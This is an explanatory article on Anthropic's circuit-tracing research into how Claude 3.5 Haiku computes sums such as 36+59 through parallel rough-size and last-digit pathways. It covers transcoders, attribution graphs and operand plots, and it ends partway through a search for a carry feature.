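# How Claude adds two numbers: parallel pathways for rough size and exact last digit

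## The finding, and how the computation was traced

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, is a language model, a neural network that learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that the model works out small sums such as 36+59 using two parallel pathways. The magnitude pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, about 92, and the last-digit pathway works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95.

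Nobody programmed addition into the model, so how it added was an open question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives two obvious guesses. The model might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might follow the longhand method that children learn at school.

The school method adds digits from right to left. For 36+59, it first adds the ones digits, 6+9=15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds the tens digits and the carry, 3+5+1=9, which gives 95. The ones digits come first because the tens digit depends on the carry, and leaving out the carry would give 85.

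A rough estimate of the sum can replace carrying. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest candidate is 95, which is three away, while 85 is seven away. Once the last digit is certain, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to determine the tens digit. According to the researchers, the model also uses a memorised table, though a much smaller one than a table of every sum. It has memorised the one-digit sums, as most people have, and the last-digit pathway uses them.

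### Two papers and two models

The evidence comes from two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and uses addition as one of its test cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from rhyming to medical questions, and examines where else the model uses its mechanisms for addition.

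Ameisen and colleagues developed much of their method on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. For addition they show results from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, because the patterns are clearer there, but they report the same structure in both models. The prompt reads "calc: 36+59=" because 18L does much better at sums with "calc:" in front. Haiku doesn't need the prefix, and the researchers kept it only to compare the two models on identical text. On these prompts, Haiku's most likely answer is right every time, and 18L's is right 98.6% of the time.

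Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer when a user asked the question in plain English and requested a one-word reply, and they found the same set of addition features. This suggests that the mechanism is not specific to the artificial prompt.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company deprecated Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 December 2025 and retired it from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, and requests to it there now fail. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own dates. Anthropic has committed to preserving the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, but has not published them, so outsiders could never trace the model in this way, even while it was on sale. They can apply the method to models whose weights are public, using a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that builds the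 same kind of graph.

### Why the answer must be ready in one pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It produces one token at a time. Each token requires a forward pass, in which the text so far runs through all the model's layers in order. Every token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list, and later layers take the running total as input.

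Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position, using many simple units called neurons. In "calc: 36+59=" the two numbers sit at different positions, and the model produces its answer at the equals sign. Attention must therefore bring information about both numbers to that position before the MLP layers there can combine it. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that in many of their graphs this transfer happens early, and most of the remaining computation takes place at the final position.

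The answer 95 is a single token. Ameisen and colleagues plot the effect of some features on the output tokens 0 to 999, with one token for each number. The model therefore has to compute both digits by the end of one pass, and cannot write the 5, carry the 1 and then work out the 9 the way a person does on paper.

The model could still in principle carry, because its layers run one after another and an earlier layer could work out a carry for a later one to use. Whichever method it uses, the model doesn't write out its working, so the researchers had to look at its internal activity.

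### Features and the cross-layer transcoder

Looking at the neurons directly doesn't help much, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts.

To get around this, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using units that are easier to interpret, called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often represents something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

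The transcoder works in two steps. At layer *k* it takes the residual stream *x*(*k*), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights *E*(*k*), and sets to zero every result that falls below a threshold. What survives is the activity of the features in that layer:

*a*(*k*) = JumpReLU( *E*(*k*) *x*(*k*) )

JumpReLU is the name of the thresholding function. Each feature then contributes to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer, with a separate set of weights *D* for each. The transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer *m* is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

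*ŷ*(*m*) = *D*(1→*m*) *a*(1) + *D*(2→*m*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*m*→*m*) *a*(*m*)

Training penalises the squared difference between *ŷ* and the true MLP output. It also penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes the traced computation far easier to read, but it can hide steps the model takes. Models often repeat or amplify the same information across layers, and a transcoder confined to single layers shows this as a long chain of near-duplicate features. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in the first layer.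 If the original model really does go through those seven steps, the simpler picture omits them. The transcoder's route to a result can therefore differ from the model's. This matters a good deal for addition, as a later section discusses.

### The local replacement model

Replacing the MLP layers with the trained transcoder's features produces the replacement model. By itself, this model is a rough copy. For 18L, the best version picked the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, partly because small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

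For this reason the researchers study a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they build afresh for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens. Then they make three changes:

- They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
- They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one, at the values the original model used on that prompt. They do the same with the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before a layer uses it.
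- At every layer and token position they add a constant equal to the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version.

These constants are the error terms, and they appear in the finished graph as error nodes. If the true value at some point was 10 and the features supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2. Nobody can interpret an error node, which marks a part of the computation that the features missed.

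After these corrections, the local replacement model exactly matches the original's internal activity and answer on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to an approximation of a curve near a single point, which is close at that point and less accurate farther away. Matching on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the two models respond alike when someone disturbs them. The researchers call this similarity in response mechanistic faithfulness, and only experiments on the original model can test it.

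### The attribution graph

A second reason for freezing attention and normalisation is that it makes the direct effect of one feature on the input to another linear. If the first feature's activity doubles, so does its contribution to the second. This makes it possible to split the input of every active feature into separate contributions and draw them as a graph.

An attribution graph has nodes of four kinds, namely the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

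*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight connecting the two. The weight adds up all the direct routes from one feature to the other, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention layers, but leaves out routes that pass through further features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to some later feature. The edge is then 1.5. Add up all the edges that arrive at the later feature and the total is its input; if the total clears the threshold, the feature is active.

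An edge can be negative, meaning that its source inhibits its target. An error node has only outgoing edges, so the computation can't be traced back past it.

The researchers take the attention patterns as given when they build the graph, so it can show that information about 59 reached the equals sign but not why attention went to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs nearly useless for some prompts, including multiple-choice questions, where choosing the right option depends on attention. The graph also contains only active features, so if the answer depends on one feature having suppressed another, the suppressed feature does not appear unless someone looks for it.

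The attention problem affects addition less than it affects multiple-choice questions, because the prompt shows plainly which two numbers to add. The interesting part is how Claude combines them.

### Pruning, supernodes and the one-in-four estimate

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To reduce it, an algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along every path and keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges among them in a similar way. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they describe them as arbitrary.

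Hundreds of nodes may still remain, many with similar roles. In another test case, which involved an acronym, three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the acronym. The researchers group such features by hand into a supernode, which they treat as one unit. They also tested automatic grouping methods, but none covered all the cases they needed.

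The simplified diagrams of 36+59 show supernodes. They also leave out features that are necessary for the computation but not very informative, such as those that only indicate that the prompt is about arithmetic.

Grouping features leaves plenty of room for judgement, and a researcher who expects two pathways might regroup them until two pathways appear. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effect of suppressing a group. The grouping could still be wrong, but they could not adjust it to suit those results.

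*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, though it adds that this figure is hard to pin down. The paper presents its successful cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in the model studied, and warns that the limits of the tools biased the selection. Even in these cases, the mechanisms it describes are a small fraction of what the model is doing. The graph for 36+59 therefore cannot show how typical such neat pathways are of the model's work in general.

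Addition is easier to test exhaustively than most of the other cases. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could record how each feature responded to every one. By contrast, researchers have to use samples of text to guess the meaning of a feature that seems to concern harmful requests.

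## What single features respond to across all two-digit sums

Ameisen and colleagues wrote each of the 10,000 sums as a prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They counted 36+59 and 59+36 as separate prompts.

The results for one feature fit in a 100 by 100 grid, where each cell shows how active the feature was on one sum. The researchers call this grid an operand plot, because the two numbers in a sum are its operands. Nikankin and colleagues had already drawn similar plots for single neurons.

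An operand plot covers all 10,000 sums in its range, whereas a sample of text leaves some cases out. If a feature is active only when the sum ends in 5, the plot shows it active on those 1,000 sums and inactive on the other 9,000. The feature may also be active on larger numbers, other operations or ordinary text, which the plot doesn't cover.

### How to read an operand plot

If *a* runs along the bottom of the grid and *b* up the side, a feature that is active whenever *b* is 59 fills the whole row for 59, because *a* makes no difference. A horizontal stripe therefore means the feature depends only on *b*, and a vertical stripe means it depends only on *a*. A feature for "*b* ends in 9" has ten thin horizontal stripes, at 9, 19, 29 and so on up to 99. A feature for "*b* is near 57" has a single thick horizontal stripe.

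If a feature depends on the sum, its plot has diagonal lines. Moving one cell right and one cell down adds 1 to *a* and subtracts 1 from *b*, so the sum stays the same. All the pairs that add to 95 lie on one line, which runs down from 0+95 to 95+0. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" has 20 such lines, for 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. A feature for "the sum is about 92" has one broad diagonal band.

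A feature that was active only on 36+59 would fill a single cell. If only the last digits matter, the feature is also active on 46+59, 36+69 and every other sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, so it fills a regular grid of 100 cells, spaced ten apart. If the order of the numbers makes no difference, it also fills a second grid for 9+6. If only the rough sizes matter, the feature is also active on sums such as 35+60 and 38+57, so it fills a blob of nearby cells.

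The researchers drew two other kinds of plot. One, the output weight plot, shows how strongly a feature directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible answer. The published plots cover answers from 0 to 99, but the researchers worked with plots that went up to 999 because some effects are visible only above 99. For example, a feature for sums ending in 95 should raise the score for 195 as well as 95.

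An embedding weight plot shows how strongly each number token directly drives a feature at the positions of the two numbers, before the equals sign. One such feature responds to numbers in the 50s. Another responds to tokens that end in the digit 6, and in ordinary text it is also active on "six" and on "June", the sixth month.

### The types of feature

Ameisen and colleagues sorted the features at the equals sign by hand, according to each feature's role in the computation and the kind of condition the numbers have to meet.

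Three roles matter most:

- An add feature detects a property of one operand, and its plot has horizontal or vertical stripes. Some add features combine two conditions with an "or". A feature for "either number ends in 9" would have stripes in both directions.
- A lookup-table feature detects a pair of properties, one for each operand. Both must hold, so its plot has dots or blobs.
- A sum feature detects a property of the result, and its plot has diagonals.

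The table gives examples of features active on 36+59. In the labels, an underscore stands for any digit, and ~ means "approximately". The last column is based on a literal reading of each label, but real features are less tidy.

| Feature | Role | Active when | Operand plot | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add _9 | add | one operand ends in 9 | ten thin stripes | 1,000 |
| add ~57 | add | one operand is near 57 | one thick stripe | depends on the width |
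| _6 + _9 | lookup-table | one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9 | regular grid of dots | 100 for each order |
| ~36 + ~60 | lookup-table | one operand is near 36 and the other near 60 | blob | depends on the width |
| sum = _5 | sum | the sum ends in 5 | 20 diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| sum = _95 | sum | the sum is 95 or 195 | two diagonal lines | 100 |
| sum ~92 | sum | the sum is near 92 | one broad diagonal band | depends on the width |

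The remaining features fall into two groups. Some are active on most of the 10,000 prompts, so they reveal little about which numbers the model is adding. The others are miscellaneous features whose odd plots often look like mixtures of stripes, grids and diagonals. These features have less influence on the answer. One of them favours "simple" answers, meaning small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. The researchers suspect that some of the less important miscellaneous features, which have roughly repeating patterns, are side effects of how the model represents numbers.

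The conditions differ in three ways, the first of which is precision. Some features require an exact last digit, some require a number within an exact range, such as 2 or 10 wide, and some have a fuzzy range from 2 to 50 wide.

Conditions also differ in whether they concern the number itself, as in "the sum is near 92", or its remainder after division. "The sum ends in 5" means the sum leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10, which mathematicians write as 5 mod 10. Similarly, "the sum ends in 95" is 95 mod 100. Most of the remainder features use 10 or 100, but the researchers also found some that use 2, 5, 25 or 50.

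Finally, a few features respond to how a number is written, such as whether it starts with "51". They have little influence on these sums, although the researchers think they may matter more in other tasks with numbers.

Many of these features directly push the model towards an answer and also influence other features. The _6 + _9 feature makes every answer ending in 5 more likely, and the rough-size features do the same for answers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the model's very last layers.

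### Why one step is not enough

Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument for why the model needs lookup-table features. Information about both numbers reaches the equals sign, but they argue that a single feature can't take it as input and detect "the sum is 5" directly.

A feature that takes both numbers as input adds up a contribution from each. On the sum *a*+*b*, its total input has the form

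*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) + *c*

where *g*(*a*) is the contribution of the first number, *h*(*b*) is the contribution of the second, and *c* is a constant. The feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold. Training can give *g* and *h* almost any shape, so they may be large for numbers that end in 6, say, and small for all others.

Now take two sums that make 5, which are 1+4 and 2+3, and swap their second numbers to get 1+3 and 2+4. The same four contributions appear before and after the swap:

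*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *g*(1) + *h*(4) + *g*(2) + *h*(3) + 2*c* = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1 and that the feature's input is 1.2 on 1+4 and 1.4 on 2+3. These inputs add up to 2.6, so the inputs on 1+3 and 2+4 must also add up to 2.6, and at least one of them must be above 1. The feature is therefore also active on at least one of these sums, which make 4 and 6, so it does not detect "the sum is 5". The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint, and it applies to any two sums whose second numbers are swapped.

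The constraint also rules out one-step features for sums near a particular value. A one-step feature for "the sum is near 92" would have to be active on both 10+82 and 82+10, but then it would also be active on at least one of 10+10 and 82+82, whose sums are 20 and 164. One step is enough for "the sum is more than 50", because each number's contribution can grow with its size.

Lookup-table features satisfy the constraint. Suppose a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when both conditions hold. It is active on 36+59 and 46+79. Swapping the second numbers gives 36+79 and 46+59, and the feature is correctly active on these too, because their sums also end in 5.

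A sum feature in a later layer can take its input from the lookup-table features. The five pairs of digits that give a last digit of 5 are 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8, and a later feature for sums ending in 5 becomes active if the feature for any of these pairs is active. The constraint no longer applies because the input doesn't come separately from the two numbers. The table needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits.

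A one-step feature cannot be active on both 6+9 and 9+6 without also being active on 6+6 or 9+9. Add features with an "or" can avoid this problem. One can detect that either number ends in 6, and another that either number ends in 9. A later feature that requires both of these to be active is active on 6+9 and 9+6, but not on 6+6 or 9+9.

### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if each number's contribution is independent of the other number. Attention may break this condition. If the amount of information it brings from the first number depends on the second, then *g* is no longer a function of *a* alone. Normalisation factors could cause the same problem. Freezing both for a single prompt doesn't help, because the argument compares four prompts and the frozen values may differ between them.

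The model could also start combining the numbers before the equals sign. Attention can carry information about 36 to the position of 59, which comes later, and an MLP layer could begin the addition there. Although the mathematics does not guarantee it, the researchers observed that most of the computation for 36+59 takes place at the equals sign, which makes an early start less of a concern.

A feature must also become active when its input rises above a threshold and stay active however large the input becomes, as the transcoder's features do by design. A unit active only when its input lay between two limits could detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

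Even when all these conditions hold, the argument proves only that some step is needed between the operands and the sum. That step need not be a lookup table. One feature could detect "the sum is at least 5" and another "the sum is at least 6", both of which the constraint allows. A later feature could subtract the second from the first, so that it is active only when the sum is exactly 5. The evidence for lookup-table features therefore comes from the operand plots, where the researchers found them.

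### Virtual weights and interference

Operand plots show when features are active, but not which features influence which others. An attribution graph shows these connections, but only for one prompt. The researchers used virtual weights to find connections that hold for every sum.

Suppose feature *s* is in layer *k* and feature *t* is in a later layer *m*. Call the lists of numbers that *s* writes to its own layer and to each later one *d*(*k*), *d*(*k*+1) and so on. By the time the computation reaches layer *m*, the residual stream contains all the lists up to *d*(*m*−1). Feature *t* has its own list of weights, *e*, which determines how much each entry in the residual stream contributes to its input. The virtual weight from *s* to *t* is

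*V*(*s*→*t*) = ( *d*(*k*) + *d*(*k*+1) + … + *d*(*m*−1) ) · *e*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the lists from *s* add up to (2, 0, 1) and the weights of *t* are (1, 3, −1), the virtual weight is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. On a prompt where *s* has an activity of 3, it contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the input of *t*.

A virtual weight is the same on every prompt. An edge in an attribution graph also includes influence that passes through attention layers, which changes from prompt to prompt. Virtual weights leave this out, so they can show how features at the equals sign affect one another, but not how the information about 36 and 59 got there.

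Most virtual weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every feature has some connection to nearly every later one. Many pairs of features with a large virtual weight between them are never active on the same text, so the connection doesn't affect what the model does. The researchers call these spurious connections interference.

One feature clearly promotes the answer 15, but the tokens it promotes most include "gag", "duty" and "temper". Promoting these unrelated tokens probably does no harm, because when the model is about to write 15, "duty" is so unlikely that a small boost won't change the output. In 18L, the small research model, a feature that promotes the names of games has some of its strongest connections to features for calendar dates, car design, oil refinement and peptides.

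To see how common the problem is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 18L features that were active on the addition prompts and appeared in their pruned graphs. They checked which of the connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers treat this as suggestive, since these pairs might be active together in a larger sample. Negative weights are harder to judge, because a strong negative weight may itself prevent two features from being active together.

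One remedy is to adjust each weight by how often the two features are active together. For a source *i* and a target *j* with activities *a*(*i*) and *a*(*j*), the researchers multiply the virtual weight by

average of *a*(*i*) × *a*(*j*), divided by the average of *a*(*j*)

With this adjustment, the game feature's strongest connections are mostly to other features about games, including billiards, sudoku and blackjack. The adjustment removes interference, but it also makes some connections with tiny virtual weights come out as strong because the two features often occur together. It also handles inhibition poorly, because a feature is seldom active at the same time as one it reliably suppresses.

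### The connections between addition features

For addition, a simpler remedy is to ignore features unrelated to it. The researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. For the 18L model, they published an interactive page showing the virtual weights between 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit sums. These features form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for the 10 million features in the model's largest transcoder.

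After this restriction, according to Ameisen and colleagues, most of the connections make sense in terms of the operand plots at either end. Their diagram of the connections in Haiku includes these examples:

- The sum = _5 feature receives input from _6 + _9, _8 + _7, _4 + _1 and other pairs of digits that make a last digit of 5.
- The _6 + _9 feature sends output to sum = _5, and also to features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35, 55 and 65. These probably become active only when features for the right rough size are active too.
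- The add _9 feature sends output to several lookup-table features that involve a 9, such as _9 + _9, _0 + _9 and _9 + _1.
- The ~36 + ~60 feature receives input from add ~57, which is active on 36+59, and from add ~62, which is not.

These connections are good evidence that the features work together in the same way on many sums. The researchers labelled the features by the sums that activate them, while the virtual weights come from a separate source, the transcoder's learned weights. If the labels were wrong or the features unrelated, there would be little reason to expect _8 + _7 to connect to sum = _5. However, the researchers relied on their own judgement that most connections make sense, and they don't say what fraction do. The weights also describe Claude only to the extent that the transcoder computes its results the same way Claude does.

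The restriction doesn't remove all the interference. The _6 + _9 feature and a feature for "the sum ends in 4" would both pass the 10-prompt test, but they should never be active on the same sum, so a small positive weight between them would be meaningless.

The minimum of 10 prompts also excludes any feature specific to one memorised sum. If the model had memorised 36+59, the feature for that sum would be active on only one prompt, or two if the order made no difference. The restricted set therefore can't show whether the model has also memorised some individual two-digit sums. The attribution graph for 36+59 is a better place to look, because the researchers did not apply this minimum there.

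### The small model and Haiku

The features in 18L belong to the same families as those in Haiku but are less precise. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this may explain why 18L gets a few of the sums wrong and Haiku gets none wrong.

The explanation is plausible and testable. If 18L's size estimates are sometimes too rough, some of its wrong answers should have the correct last digit but be off by exactly ten. If its last-digit features are at fault, the last digit should be wrong. The researchers report only the two models' overall accuracy, which is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

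The difference could also come from the transcoders, since each model has its own. The largest 18L transcoder has a third as many features as the largest Haiku transcoder, and having fewer features might lead to coarser distinctions. But the 18L transcoder reproduces its model more accurately, with a normalised error of about 11.5% compared with 21.7% for Haiku's. The less precise features in 18L are therefore unlikely to be just the result of a less accurate transcoder.

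Two models of different sizes share the same families of features, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Haiku. But Anthropic trained both models, and the researchers used the same kind of transcoder on both, so the agreement can't rule out that the method itself favours features of this kind.

### Mistakes in labelling the features

Before looking at the operand plots, the researchers tried to label the addition features in the usual way, from examples of text. They report making numerous mistakes, such as labeling a _6 + _9 feature as a "sum ends in 5" feature.

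The feature was mislabeled "sum ends in 5" because every example on which it was active added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and those sums all end in 5. The examples did not show that the feature is inactive on 7+8 and 1+4, whose sums also end in 5. An operand plot makes the difference clear, since this feature appears as a grid of dots, while a feature for any sum ending in 5 appears as diagonal lines.

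The _6 + _9 feature detects a particular pair of digits, and the sum feature then collects the results from several such pairs. An explanation that confuses the two features leaves out the intermediate step of detecting the pair.

The researchers also had trouble telling apart rough-size features of different widths. A handful of examples with answers between 88 and 96 would fit a feature that covers a range of 10 as well as one that covers a range of 50. They also sometimes couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were common in the text. For instance, if most of the sums in the text involve prices ending in 99, a feature for all sums could look like a feature for numbers ending in 99.

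People made all these mistakes, and automatic labelling would not easily have prevented them. The researchers sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for features about refusals, where there may be dozens of slightly different ones. They suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" already group features that have different functions at different depths in the model.

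## The graph for 36+59, step by step

The attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" links the features into a route from the two numbers to the answer.

Both papers include the same simplified diagram of this graph. Each box in the middle is a supernode. In such diagrams, Lindsey and colleagues draw an arrow between two boxes if one has a strong direct effect on the other, so a missing arrow can mean a weak effect or none.

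The diagram shows input features at each number's position for its last digit, exact value and rough size. For 36 these are _6, 36 and ~30, and for 59 they are _9, 59 and ~59. Attention layers bring this information to the equals sign, where the add, lookup-table and sum features compute the answer.

### The last-digit pathway

Lindsey and colleagues describe this pathway as a chain of four features:

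1. The _9 feature is active at the position of 59, because 59 ends in 9.
2. At the equals sign, _9 activates add _9, which stands for "add something ending in 9". This is half of a sum, with the other number still missing.
3. The add _9 feature helps to activate _6 + _9. This lookup-table feature also needs the last digit of 36, which arrives through attention.
4. The _6 + _9 feature activates sum = _5.

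The paper describes the first step as "left operand ends in a 9", but 59 is the right operand in 36+59, so "left" is probably a slip.

In the diagram, the last digit of 59 passes through an add feature, but 36 has no matching "add _6" box. This may only be a result of simplifying the graph, or the computation may work this way. The arithmetic doesn't require an add feature, because the intermediate step that the parallelogram constraint calls for, _6 + _9, could in principle take both digits straight from the input features.

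So far, the pathway resembles the start of the school method, except that a child keeps both digits of 6+9=15, while sum = _5 represents only the 5.

### The magnitude pathway and its two branches

Lindsey and colleagues describe a single magnitude pathway. The add ~57 feature ("add something near 57") activates ~36 + ~60, which then activates sum ~92.

Ameisen and colleagues draw three major paths because they split the magnitude pathway into a moderate-precision path and a low-precision path. The moderate-precision path, in the middle of the diagram, goes through ~36 + ~60. The low-precision path, on the left, goes through a coarser lookup-table feature, ~40 + ~50. The table groups the boxes by path, which is a simplification because an input feature may feed more than one path.

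| Stage | Low precision | Moderate precision | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features of 36 | ~30 | 36 | _6 |
| Input features of 59 | ~59 | 59 | _9 |
| Add features | none shown | add ~57 | add _9 |
| Lookup-table features | ~40 + ~50 | ~36 + ~60 | _6 + _9 |
| Sum features | sum ~92 | sum ~92 | sum = _5 |

The numbers in the magnitude labels don't add up exactly because each label gives the rough location of a range, and the feature is active across the whole range. For example, 36+60 is 96 and 40+50 is 90, yet both paths lead to sum ~92. The add ~57 feature is active on this prompt because 59 is close enough to 57. Likewise, sum ~92 is active on 95 and on neighbouring sums, so it is imprecise to say that Claude estimates the answer as 92.

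The two papers also use "low-precision" differently, though the features are the same in both. Lindsey and colleagues use the term for the path through ~36 + ~60, which Ameisen and colleagues class as moderate precision.

Whether there are two paths or three depends partly on how one groups the features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the features inside one box differ in precision, and someone could divide them into four paths or leave them as one. The distinction between the last digit and the rough size is less arbitrary, because the two kinds of feature carry different information about the sum. A last-digit feature responds the same way to 5, 15 and 95, while a rough-size feature responds the same way to 94 and 95. The low and moderate paths also combine at sum ~92, before either joins the last digit. Two pathways is therefore a fair summary, although it omits that the model estimates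 the size in more than one way.

Combining several estimates may make the result more precise. As an invented example, suppose one feature is active for sums from 75 to 100 and another for sums from 91 to 120. Each range contains three numbers ending in 5, so neither is narrow enough to single out 95. If both features are active, the sum must be between 91 and 100, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

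### Where the pathways join

The pathways meet at the sum = _95 feature, which takes input from sum = _5 and sum ~92. If neither input alone is enough to activate the feature, it is active only when the sum ends in 5 and is near 92.

This feature is also active on sums of 195, such as 98+97, so it doesn't fully determine the answer. (For those sums it must get its size information from other features, since 195 is far from 92.) It raises the scores of both 95 and 195, but sum ~92 can separate them because it directly raises the score of 95 and not that of 195.

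Ameisen and colleagues say the pathways "constructively interfere" to give the answer, a term from physics for waves that reinforce each other when their peaks coincide. In the model, the features add to the scores of the possible answers, and 95 is the answer that gets a large contribution from both pathways.

The next table illustrates this with invented scores. The last-digit pathway adds 6 points to the score of every answer ending in 5. The magnitude pathway adds 10 points to the score of the answer 92, and one point less for each step away from 92, down to zero.

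| Answer | Points for last digit | Points for size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 92 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 94 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 95 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 195 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The magnitude pathway alone would produce 92, and the last-digit pathway alone would leave 85, 95 and 195 tied. Together they produce 95, but only if the last-digit pathway is strong enough. If it added 2 points instead of 6, then 95 would have 9 points and lose to 92. A feature such as sum = _95 makes the result safer because it adds points to 95 but not to 92 or 85.

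The answer in the graph therefore comes from several partial rules acting together, and the model never works out "9" and "5" separately and then joins them. Ameisen and colleagues contrast this with "a coherent procedural program with a single confident output" and call the structure a "Graph of Heuristics". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows down the answer without determining it.

### Why a rough estimate is enough

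An estimate within 4 of the true sum is enough to find the sum once the last digit is known. If the estimate is *e*, the true sum is one of the ten integers from *e* − 4 to *e* + 5. Any ten consecutive integers contain exactly one number with a given last digit, so the number in this range with the right last digit is the true sum.

The calculations that follow illustrate the arithmetic. They are not measurements of what Claude does.

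For 36+59, an estimate of 92 gives the range 88 to 97, which contains 95 but not 85. An estimate of 89 gives the range 85 to 94, where the only number ending in 5 is 85, which is ten too low.

An estimate of 90 is a borderline case, because 85 and 95 are both 5 away. The range from *e* − 4 to *e* + 5 includes 95, but a range from *e* − 5 to *e* + 4 would include 85 instead.

Estimating the sum to within 4 is easy. Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2, so the sum of the rounded numbers is off by at most 4. For 36+59 this gives 35+60=95, and the method works for any pair of whole numbers.

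Rounding to the nearest ten is too coarse to identify the answer from its last digit. It turns 36+59 into 40+60=100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. It turns 34+54 into 30+50=80, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 78, not the correct 88. This may be why a path of moderate precision is useful. The labels in the diagram are consistent with this, since ~40 + ~50 is about 90, halfway between 85 and 95, while ~36 + ~60 is about 96, which is much closer to 95 than to 105. But the labels are so approximate that this is only weak evidence.

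The sum 31+54=85 needs no carry. Its tens digits are 3 and 5, as in 36+59, and its last digit is also 5, because 1+4=5. If the rough estimate is 83, the range is 79 to 88, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 85.

The procedure is the same for both sums. The last-digit pathway gives "ends in 5" each time, so only the size estimate can distinguish 85 from 95. The tens digits give 30+50=80 in both cases, so the estimate must also use the ones digits, at least precisely enough to separate 59, which is almost 60, from 54, which is in the middle of the fifties.

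### Looking for a carry

In the account above, Claude doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The tens digit comes from the estimate of the whole sum, which already includes the effect of the carry. That estimate is higher for 36+59 than for 31+54 because the numbers are larger.

This shows that the model can add without a carry, but it might still have a carry feature. Such a feature would be active whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. That is true of 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs, so the feature would fill 4,500 of the 10,000 cells in its operand plot, forming a triangle in every ten-by-ten block.

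The model could easily build a carry feature. Each number would contribute its last digit, and the feature would activate when the total exceeds 9.5. The total is 15 for 36+59, so the feature would activate, and 5 for 31+54, so it would not. The parallelogram constraint allows this, so a carry feature needs only one step, whereas sum = _5 needs at least two. If Claude doesn't use a carry feature, it isn't because its architecture rules one out.

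A good test is to compare 36+59 with 30+65. Both make 95, but only 36+59 needs a carry, so a carry feature would be active on 36+59 and inactive on 30+65. Going through the boxes at the equals sign with this in mind leaves only one candidate:

- The sum features fail the test. Both prompts have the same sum, so sum = _5, sum ~92 and sum = _95 should be active on both.
- The add features depend on a property of one number, which isn't enough to tell whether there is a carry. For example, add _9 is active on 36+59, which needs a carry, and on 30+59, which doesn't.
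- The rough-size lookup-table features don't separate the two cases either. Going by its label, ~36 + ~60 is active on 36+60, which needs no carry, as well as on 36+59.
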